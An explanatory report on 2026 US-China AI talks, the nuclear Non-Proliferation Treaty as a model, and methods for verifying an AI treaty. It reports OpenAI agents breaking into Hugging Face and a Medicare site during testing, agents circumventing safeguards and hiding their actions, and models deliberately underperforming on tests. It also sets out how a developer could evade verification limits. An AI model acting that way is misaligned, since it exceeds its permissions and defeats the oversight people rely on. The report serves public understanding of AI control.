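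Yet Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint", perhaps because of translation. "Joint" suggests that the same rules would bind both countries, while "minimum" suggests only modest rules. Without a text of the agreement, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the leaders had particular rules in mind.

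In China's account of the meeting, as Thorbecke describes it, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The phrase resembles Albanese's and is just as broad. Xi may well have meant it, but it did not commit China to anything another country could check.

Trump's two statements can be reconciled. The United States could refuse a rule that he negotiated with Xi, whereas a "globalist scheme" would give other governments influence over American companies. On that reading, he was open to Albanese's call for the two countries to cooperate, but not to the global framework that Albanese also wanted.

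The most specific result was an agreement on military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia and said competition over AI would not affect it, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

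In that interview, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include an AI system choosing a single vehicle as a target. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which might not include that choice. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean that a person must approve each strike, or only that a person watches a screen and can intervene. An army could follow the weaker reading while changing very little about how it uses AI.

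No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, Voice of America reported in November, so the public account of it came from Bessent. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work more than a week after the meeting. In November 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden had affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement would cover far more weapons and decisions, but its basis is weaker because the published accounts of the 2024 meeting included the Biden agreement.

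### China's position and the complaints on both sides

China presented itself throughout as the country that wanted to cooperate. On 28 September it welcomed the new forum, which The Express Tribune reported under the headline *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The next day its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, told *Newsweek* that the two countries had a special responsibility to install "guardrails and brakes" together and should not engage in an arms race. The state-run China Daily reported his remarks.

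Xie also argued that open-source AI does not create insecurity and that the real danger comes from "technological decoupling", or efforts to separate the two countries' technology industries. This argument suits China, whose companies publish many of their models and want access to American chips. But a company cannot recall a model it has published or see what people do with it, so safeguards that depend on monitoring customers no longer work. In September, Bessent also supported open-source development, wanting the United States to produce more such models to counter China, ABC News reported.

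China's main complaint is that the United States calls for cooperation on safety while holding back Chinese technology. Its officials accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI because of its proposals to contain China. The criticism has some basis, since Amodei asked for China's cooperation and for tighter controls on its chips in the same essay.

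The timing of American policy strengthened the complaint. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, AsiaOne reported. Bessent noted that China had ordered few H200s while trying to build its own chips, and he thought it was "probably many years behind".

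The United States complained about security and copying. Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. In effect, he was arguing that falling behind would be very harmful. That is a reason to race if China races, but it does not show that the United States should refuse an agreement that China kept.

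### The dispute over copied models

The US government also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, ABC News reported. The method is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The company that owns the stronger model can mistake the questions for heavy use by ordinary customers, especially if they come from many accounts.

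On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique. In the same report, an unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of these people is neutral, and outsiders cannot easily measure how much of a model's ability comes from copied answers.

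If China's progress depends mainly on distillation, its companies can catch up with American models but will struggle to overtake them, because they need a stronger model to learn from. An American slowdown would later slow China too. Trump's warning is more convincing if Chinese companies are advancing mostly through their own research, since they could continue past the point where the Americans stopped.

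Distillation also makes a lead less valuable, because a rival can close part of the gap within months at much lower cost. This weakens the claim that the country in front "wins". Distillation hinders cooperation too. It gives American companies a reason to disclose as little as possible about their models, even when the information would help others make AI safer, and Chinese officials can dismiss the restrictions as protection for American business.

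### What was in place by December

By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other about incidents. They had not published any shared test, capability threshold or limit on development. The table shows the status of each commitment.

| Commitment | Announced | What was publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | After the Washington summit, by both governments | The next exchange was due in November; two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced a separate date |
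| Channel for AI incidents | After the Washington summit, by both governments | No published staffing, threshold or procedure by 17 November |
| "Joint guardrails" | At the Shenzhen talks, by Trump | No details |
| Human involvement in military decisions | After the Shenzhen talks, by Bessent | No written text; neither side had explained how it would work by 28 November |

It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November or counted the Shenzhen talks as the promised exchange. Governments sometimes keep crisis procedures secret, so the channel may be further along than is publicly known. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs and the trade truce still to settle.

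None of the coverage connects these steps to Albanese. Berkowitz's report on the Washington agreement does not mention him, and neither do the accounts in ABC News and AsiaOne. He is unlikely to have influenced the September agreement, because Bessent was already negotiating the incident channel on the weekend of the interview, and days earlier reporters already expected AI to be on the agenda. Albanese's private contacts with either government could have mattered without becoming public. But he did not claim credit in advance, and told reporters only that it was good the two leaders were meeting.

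## The nuclear treaty as a model for AI

After two summits, the United States and China had no published limit on AI development and no inspectors to verify compliance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Albanese apparently cited as a precedent, has had both limits and inspectors for more than half a century. How useful it is as a model for AI depends on why two hostile powers wanted it, and on whether inspectors could measure anything in AI as reliably as they measure uranium and plutonium.

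### What the treaty requires

The treaty divides its members into two classes. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. Any other country must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since.

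The main duties are these:

- **Article I:** nuclear-weapon states must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire them.
- **Article II:** non-nuclear-weapon states must not receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.
- **Article III:** non-nuclear-weapon states must accept inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. No member may export such material, or equipment for producing it, to them without the same inspection.
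- **Article IV:** all members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to share the technology.
- **Article VI:** all members must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, which work much like an audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and look for discrepancies. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

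Inspectors can raise the alarm but cannot stop a government from building a bomb, and the treaty has no procedure for punishing violations. Article X also lets a member leave on three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

### How rivals came to agree

The campaign for a nuclear treaty began with Ireland, a small neutral country. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that the nuclear powers stop supplying the weapons and that other states stop trying to get them. The historian Mervyn O'Driscoll describes his efforts in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. Aiken had to withdraw his first draft resolution and settle for a vote on one paragraph, which said that more nuclear states would endanger peace. It passed 37 to 0, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc supported it, while Western-aligned countries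 abstained because NATO was considering ways to share American nuclear weapons among its members.

Aiken tried again each year. American officials called one version "potentially dangerous", according to *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*, but John F. Kennedy's administration was more willing to work with him. The diplomat Seán Ronan described one draft to his superiors in Dublin (Ronan, 1961, in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*). It already contained the central bargain and a commitment to inspection. The Irish worded the final resolution to avoid the dispute over NATO. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously on 4 December 1961, as a member of the Irish delegation recalled in The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*. The United States and the Soviet Union had never before voted the same way on arms control at the UN.

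The United States and the Soviet Union took almost six more years to produce a treaty text. The main obstacle was an American plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow opposed because it might give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. Washington had largely abandoned the plan by August 1965. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, had made both governments more worried about which country would develop nuclear weapons next.

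On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. They left Article III blank because they had not agreed on inspections. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that Western European countries wanted to keep their own regional inspectorate, but Soviet officials suspected that NATO allies would use it to evade the IAEA. Moscow accepted an American compromise in January 1968. The August drafts also had no article on disarmament, which Mexico and other non-aligned states later pressed the superpowers to add. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

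The rivals agreed on what to prohibit before they agreed on how to check it, which is encouraging for AI because an unsolved verification problem need not prevent talks from starting. Their reason for agreeing is less encouraging. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, traces their cooperation on the two central articles to policies against giving nuclear weapons to countries without them, which each had already adopted alone. President Lyndon Johnson openly acknowledged the inequality when he announced the draft, saying the issue was "not whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not", but whether nations would stop a bad situation from getting worse (Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*).

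The treaty's firmest prohibition thus fell on other countries, whereas a limit on frontier AI would fall mainly on the United States and China, the two states that would have to propose it. A promise to keep the most dangerous models away from everyone else, including terrorists, would be closer to the 1967 bargain, but even that would hurt China's open-source developers.

Aiken's campaign shows that a small state can put such a subject on the agenda and keep it there. His critics at home said a "tiny country" should leave global questions to the great powers. He accepted part of this argument and, after 1961, left the detailed negotiation to the governments that had the weapons. The treaty took effect about twelve years after his first proposal, a pace far too slow for a danger as near as the one Amodei feared.

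Australia was among the countries reluctant to join the treaty. In April 1968 Prime Minister John Gorton told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that he strongly objected to giving up the nuclear option for 25 years when Australia could not know how its region would develop. Officials at the Australian Atomic Energy Commission told visiting Americans that they could build a weapon at very short notice. Australia signed the treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1973, after Albanese's party, Labor, had come to power.

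### The treaty's record

The treaty has 190 members, or 191 counting North Korea, more than any other arms control agreement (Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*). India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, never signed. South Sudan has not joined either, but it has no weapons programme.

In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build the bomb. The National Security Archive counts only five that have done so since the treaty: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa then gave up its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Nobody knows how many countries would have gone ahead without it, and scholars the Archive cites disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. Morten Maerli and Sverre Lodgaard believe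 the number would be much higher without it. Etel Solingen credits it with some successes but thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more.

North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested its first device in 2006, and some members still dispute that the withdrawal was valid (BASIC (2018)). Before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" by developing the means to make bomb material under the treaty, and then leave and build weapons quickly. An AI treaty with a similar exit would have the same weakness, because a government could accumulate chips under inspection, give notice and start training.

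Iran may withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On 20 September, the day of Albanese's interview, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a new attempt to leave, and members of parliament were still debating it in November (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)). The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran complained that the United States and Israel had attacked nuclear sites that were under inspection. Other governments could conclude from the attacks that opening a site to inspectors does not protect it.

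The dispute contributed to the failure of the treaty's review conference in May 2026. Diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks in New York, where the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, and its president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The divisions persisted in November, according to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026).

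Non-nuclear states have complained for much longer that the nuclear powers ignore Article VI. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. The world total has fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than countries deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects it to start rising. SIPRI researcher Hans Kristensen sees growing evidence that nuclear-weapon states are "sidelining, and even walking away from" their disarmament commitments. Frustrated governments have written a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons and held its first review conference in late 2026, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

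The treaty has therefore restrained countries without nuclear weapons more effectively than countries that have them. This suggests that a treaty with the same design may not effectively restrain the United States and China, the two leaders in AI.

### How AI differs from nuclear material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) to sustain an explosive chain reaction, and producing it takes large industrial plants. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, few enough for inspectors to watch. Chips are also easier to count than a liquid or a powder because each is a separate object with a serial number.

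A bomb physically requires a minimum amount of plutonium, but engineers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation. The parties would have to keep tightening any limit on chips, because one that was adequate one year would be too loose the next.

Copying is a harder problem. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An audit can reveal a theft of plutonium because the stock shrinks, but someone can steal a model by copying it and leave the original in place. An AI version of Article I would therefore depend more on computer security than on audits. Distillation would also let a rival copy some of a model's abilities without taking the file.

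Companies build frontier models, but companies also run nuclear power stations, and Article III covers all peaceful nuclear activity within a state's territory or under its jurisdiction. A government that signed an AI treaty could likewise answer for its companies, though it would find it harder to know what they were doing. OpenAI took months to discover that its models were using a shared message board, so the US government could hardly have reported it to anyone else.

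Inspectors can also tell civilian uranium from bomb-grade uranium by measuring it. The uranium in most power reactor fuel is less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons generally use uranium that is about 90 per cent. No measurement sorts AI models this way, because the skill that lets a model find security flaws in a hospital's network for engineers to repair also lets it find them for a thief.

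Governments also have no agreed threshold for AI. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device by a certain date, which seismographs and fallout could confirm, but AI development has no comparable event. Governments could ban models above some level of ability, but they would have to agree on the tests, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them. They could instead limit the computation used in training, which is easier to define but only roughly predicts what the finished model can do.

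### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

Much of the research on verification starts with chips because the alternatives are harder to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that the world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to contain AI chips. Developers will also probably learn to train one model across several distant sites, so no single building would look large enough to matter.

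**Chip tracking** would follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre that uses it. Inspectors could tell if part of a shipment disappeared, or if a declared site held fewer chips than its records showed. They would miss chips sold before tracking began unless governments declared those too, and they could not determine from the count alone what the chips were being used for.

How much a missing shipment matters depends on the treaty's limit. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ calculations for one training run, a figure that Californian lawmakers have used to define frontier models. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in practice, so one chip would need about 2.9 million days to reach the limit. The table shows how many chips would have to share that work, and how many would be enough if better methods produced an equally capable model with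 a tenth of the computation.

| Length of training run | Chips needed | Chips needed after a tenfold improvement in methods |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 9,600 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 790 |

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, a 90-day run on 32,000 chips would draw about 45 megawatts and would be difficult to hide. The 790 chips in the bottom row would need about one megawatt, which many ordinary buildings could supply. Tracking could reliably catch a government in a hurry, but it might miss a much smaller diversion by a patient government with good engineers.

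**On-chip mechanisms** would make a chip report where it is or how its owner is using it. They could show that a chip had moved to another country without requiring an inspector to visit. They would miss older chips that lacked the feature, and any chip whose owner had disabled it or faked its reports. In 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify* judged secure versions to be at least two years away. Until then, tracking would depend on physical inspection, which needs little new technology but a lot of political will.

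**Data centre inspection** checks what chips are being used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban large-scale training while letting companies keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. Inspectors would continuously check total chip use at declared sites. If they could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what a running chip is doing, but a shutdown also stops any useful work. Inspection would miss undeclared sites, so it would need to be combined with chip tracking. Companies would resist giving inspectors, some perhaps from a rival country, a close view of their code and weights.

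The draft **limits connections between chips** to separate training from ordinary use. In training, groups of chips work on different data and repeatedly combine their results. In ordinary use, they mainly receive questions and send back answers, which takes far less traffic. For a model with a trillion weights, one exchange of results involves about two terabytes. Over a connection limited to one gigabit a second, each exchange would take almost four and a half hours, so a training run with 100,000 exchanges would last about 50 years.

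A developer could get around the limit by changing the training method. If the groups combined their results only once every 500 steps, the same run would need 200 exchanges, and the traffic would take 37 days. The model might be somewhat worse, but the ban would have failed. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, causes another difficulty because much of the computation goes into producing attempted answers. An inspector who watches only the traffic could mistake this for a company serving its customers.

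The draft also proposes limits on numerical precision, meaning how many digits a chip keeps in each calculation. AI generally needs less precision than many scientific simulations, so a chip restricted to high-precision work would run AI slowly. The limit could help keep a weather-forecasting centre from secretly training AI models, but it could not separate permitted AI from forbidden AI.

**Checks on training runs** would examine a company's work more closely. A developer could save copies of a model at regular intervals and record the data used in between. Inspectors could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether they arrived at nearly the same weights. This could expose a developer that hid data or greatly understated the computation used in a declared run. It would not detect undeclared runs, and inspectors would still have to test the finished model's behaviour,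 because a harmless-looking record would not prove that the model was safe.

None of these methods alone comes close to the IAEA's accounting, but together they could probably make a large secret training run risky for a country that had accepted inspectors. They are weakest against small runs, copied models and dangerous uses of existing models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belong in the last category if OpenAI had finished training them.

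### Whether the comparison holds

The best argument for trying is still the one Johnson made in 1967, that a treaty need not be fair or complete to be worth having if a bad situation would otherwise get worse. O'Driscoll's history supports this. Aiken recognised that the superpowers shared an interest in a treaty while they were still enemies, and that agreeing on one danger could ease tension over others. AI also has a physical bottleneck in its chip factories. Governments could start registering new chips now, without first agreeing on what level of AI is too dangerous, and use the register later if they wanted a limit.

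Selezneva's account provides the best argument against using the nuclear treaty as a model for AI. Her evidence suggests that the superpowers put into a treaty what each was already doing for its own reasons. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a comparable policy of holding back its own AI companies. Better inspection would not change that, because it helps only governments that want a deal and fear being cheated.

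This objection is convincing against a treaty that limits how fast the two leaders develop AI, but much less so against one that stops dangerous models from spreading. The nuclear precedent for the first, more ambitious aim is a separate series of arms limitation treaties, which Washington and Moscow began signing in 1972 to cap their own missiles. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, without asking permission. Satellites can also show where large data centres are, but not whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or answer questions.

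## The leaders' statement and the talks at the United Nations

Within two days of the *Insiders* broadcast, Albanese and 21 other leaders issued a statement of about 250 words on frontier AI. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had started the initiative. Stubb's office published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, while world leaders were gathering in New York.

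Støre was reacting to warnings from inside the AI companies. In an interview published on 16 September, he said that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, "we would have stepped in" (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), "AI warnings have made Støre phone abroad"). Stepping in is harder than this comparison suggests, because governments license arms makers on their own territory and the companies behind these warnings are American. Støre therefore phoned other leaders.

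### What the leaders asked for

The statement contains separate requests to companies, to governments and to the members of the UN.

**Companies** should develop "transparent safety protocols", including independent evaluation and mandatory testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour before a model is released. Qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks".

In practice, a developer would have to give outside evaluators a nearly finished model well before launch. The evaluators would try to get it to help with a biological weapon or break into a network, and would check whether it disobeys when it has the chance. They would need more access than customers get, such as a version of the model without its trained refusals, which shows what an attacker could do after getting around them. The leaders do not say how much access is sufficient, who decides which evaluators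 are qualified, or what should happen to a model that fails.

"Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because only a government can make a test compulsory. For most frontier models, the US or Chinese government has the most direct power to do so. The signatories could require the tests for any model sold in their own countries, but they did not promise to.

Even a strict test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 10,000 tasks. Evaluators who run 1,000 trials have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and they would need about 30,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would go seriously wrong about 100 times a day.

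Testing is also risky. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so a rule requiring more tests should also cover how developers contain the systems being tested. The leaders mention AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" in their introduction, but none of their requests deals with containment.

Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A reporting system would need a definition of "serious", a deadline, an office to receive the reports and a rule on who may read them. It would also need national laws requiring companies to report incidents to their governments.

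The Hugging Face case shows how much the sharing of reports depends on the company's home country. The break-in took place between May and July, according to *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News report carried by Global Issues. OpenAI is an American company, and the United States did not sign. Even if all the signatories had been sharing reports by then, they would probably have learned of the attack only from OpenAI, Hugging Face or the press.

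The leaders promised access for every region partly to help countries that have no institute able to test a frontier model. Keeping that promise would mean sharing results, training staff and lending evaluators, but nobody pledged the money for this in the statement.

UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger agreed duties or consultations).

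"Explore" is the loosest word in the statement, since a government could fulfil the request by attending a meeting and deciding against the idea. "Enable verification" is weaker than "verify", because a body that enables verification might only publish methods for others to use, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites.

"Convene" is also a modest term. Governments might agree, for example, on a test of whether a model can attack a well-defended network without human help. If a model passed the test, its developer or an evaluator would notify the institution, which would call a meeting. Nothing in the statement would oblige the developer to hold the model back while the governments talked.

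Some accounts made the proposal sound stronger than it did in the statement. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish announcement of the initiative by the President of the Republic of Finland, describes Stubb as encouraging UN members to act so that such institutions would exist, and omits the word "explore". A Norwegian fact box based on NTB, the national news agency, said the institution would summon states that cross the agreed limits. That sounds like calling offenders to account, but in the statement AI models cross the threshold, and the meeting is a consultation.

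The leaders warn that frontier models are developing quickly and pose serious risks if poorly managed, but they do not ask for any limit on the speed of development. Albanese could therefore sign the joint text without changing his position. Støre went further in the Finnish announcement, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

The statement was not legally binding. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that it contained no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions. He called it a promise to want to make rules, not the rules themselves (Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, "Harsh criticism of Støre's AI appeal").

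### Who signed and who did not

The Finnish page lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Ursula von der Leyen signed as the Commission's president. Finland had two signatories, Stubb and the prime minister, and the other 19 countries had one each. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries.

The published counts vary, mostly because people counted different things:

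| Source | Count | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish president's office, 21 September | 22 leaders from 20 countries | Correct if the 22 include von der Leyen |
| The Next Web, 22 September | 21 countries and the Commission | Finland counted twice, or one late signature |
| Future of Life Institute, 24 September | 22 countries | People counted as countries |
| Teraz.sk, 2 November | About 30 countries | New signatures |

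*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the figure of 21. The statement stayed open to other leaders, and about 30 countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). Only this last count clearly reflects growth. According to the Teraz.sk headline, Norway was by then asking the EU to focus on concrete results in AI.

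The original group included Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and South Africa as well as eight of the EU's 27 member states. A text that suits so many governments is likely to be vague, but the group's variety makes it harder to dismiss the initiative as a European project.

The countries that matter most for frontier AI were absent on 22 September. Stanciuc names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. But Emmanuel Macron, the French president, pressed for stronger controls at the UN that week, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement himself. Eriksen reported that Støre acknowledged international control could not succeed without the United States and China.

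Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, told NRK that Støre's signature does not determine what an American company develops. He accepted that such appeals might help in the long run, but said the race was happening now. Goodwin also thought Europe focused too much on regulating AI and too little on building it. If he is right, the signatories are partly responsible for their weak position, because a country with a frontier AI developer could set rules for it directly.

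### The scientific panel's warning

On the day the statement came out, the UN's new scientific panel gave the leaders reason to doubt that testing alone would be enough. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist. The UN does not review the panel's findings, but the panel is meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

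The panel's first brief examined the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers had long said that loss of control requires three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

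The experts drew two lessons. The first concerns lapses in basic cybersecurity, which companies know how to fix. The second, more serious lesson is that agents trained with today's methods may form their own goals, deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security would help with this too, but the panel left open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

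The panel used its much-quoted word "unravelling" in this sense, to describe the "traditional model of safeguarding", the general approach of building a safeguard and expecting it to hold against a system that does not adapt. UN News wrote instead that "current firewalls" were unravelling, which suggests that particular defences were failing everywhere. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable.

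One incident is limited evidence for a claim about how companies train AI agents in general. The panel considered it alongside wider research, and Bengio said it was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals. The brief was also an advance, unedited version, published in time for the leaders' meetings. The incident alone is enough to support the brief's weaker conclusion that stopping one attack does not show that people can reliably stop the next.

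The brief raises a difficulty for the leaders' first request. The panel found that governments' task was shifting from AI models to AI agents. An agent's behaviour depends on the tools it can use, the systems it can reach and the other agents it works with, as well as its model. A model could therefore pass a test before release but cause harm once a customer connects it to email and payment systems. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, called for "system-level assurance" that covers the AI and its surroundings. Lu pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which use incident reports, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but warned that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

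### The speeches and the Security Council briefing

Guterres went further than the signatories on the pace of AI development. According to Aguirre, he used his farewell address on 22 September to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI and warn against killer robots. Amodei also used the word "pacing". The Finnish announcement says Guterres considers uncontrolled AI one of three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. Albanese had avoided the word "existential" when Speers suggested it. A secretary-general can speak more freely about such matters than a prime minister, partly because he has no power to carry out what he calls for.

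On 23 September, the day after Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's Delangue briefed the Security Council. According to Aguirre, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Amodei also proposed his ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

The executives' requests closely matched those that the leaders of about 20 governments made in their statement the same week, but this agreement did not settle who should act first. The leaders asked companies to test their models, and the executives asked for common standards, which governments would have to help write, so each side could wait for the other. Companies can end the wait by admitting evaluators at once, as Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, but a common standard would also bind competitors that make no such promise.

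A briefing imposes no duties on states, and the United States or China could veto any resolution that did.

### Albanese's speeches

Albanese spoke about AI several times during the week. In remarks prepared for a summit on multilateralism before the General Assembly debate, he listed the rise of AI with wars, inflation and the fuel crisis among the "incredibly serious challenges" that no country could solve alone (The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026)). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was due to attend the summit, although India had not signed the leaders' statement.

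At the event on protecting children, Albanese's remark about loss of control was his most direct public reference to the danger the UN panel had described the day before. He could cite Australia's social media ban there as part of his record.

Albanese addressed the General Assembly on 24 September, or 25 September in Australia. By then Australians had learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics website. Albanese called this "unacceptable" and said it was why Australia had been "leading the way" in setting standards for AI, according to AAP's report in The Queenslander, *‘Only do it together’* (2026). He had announced the standards in July, so if he learned of the intrusion when the public did, it can't have been the original reason for them. He more likely meant that it showed why they were needed.

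Albanese said AI was evolving at a "furious pace" but added, "We can't ignore AI or prevent it." He wanted standards that make AI work for people. He also argued that the UN's mission could not be left to the great powers, subcontracted to "the world's richest companies" or "dictated by the pace of technology". That passage comes close to criticizing the AI race, though it names no one involved, and it also supported Australia's bid for a Security Council seat.

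Trump and Xi were meeting in Washington the same day, but neither AAP's report nor Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026) mentions a new appeal to the United States and China to cooperate on AI. In both accounts, Albanese spoke to all the UN's members and presented Australia as an example. He may have thought a public appeal would be unhelpful during the summit, particularly as he had already welcomed the meeting.

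### The objection that practical measures were missing

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the week's calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". Its president, Anthony Aguirre, wanted every country to adopt four measures immediately:

- licences that a company can get only by guaranteeing that its systems are safe and controllable, before development and again before release
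- liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement
- exclusion from a country's market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

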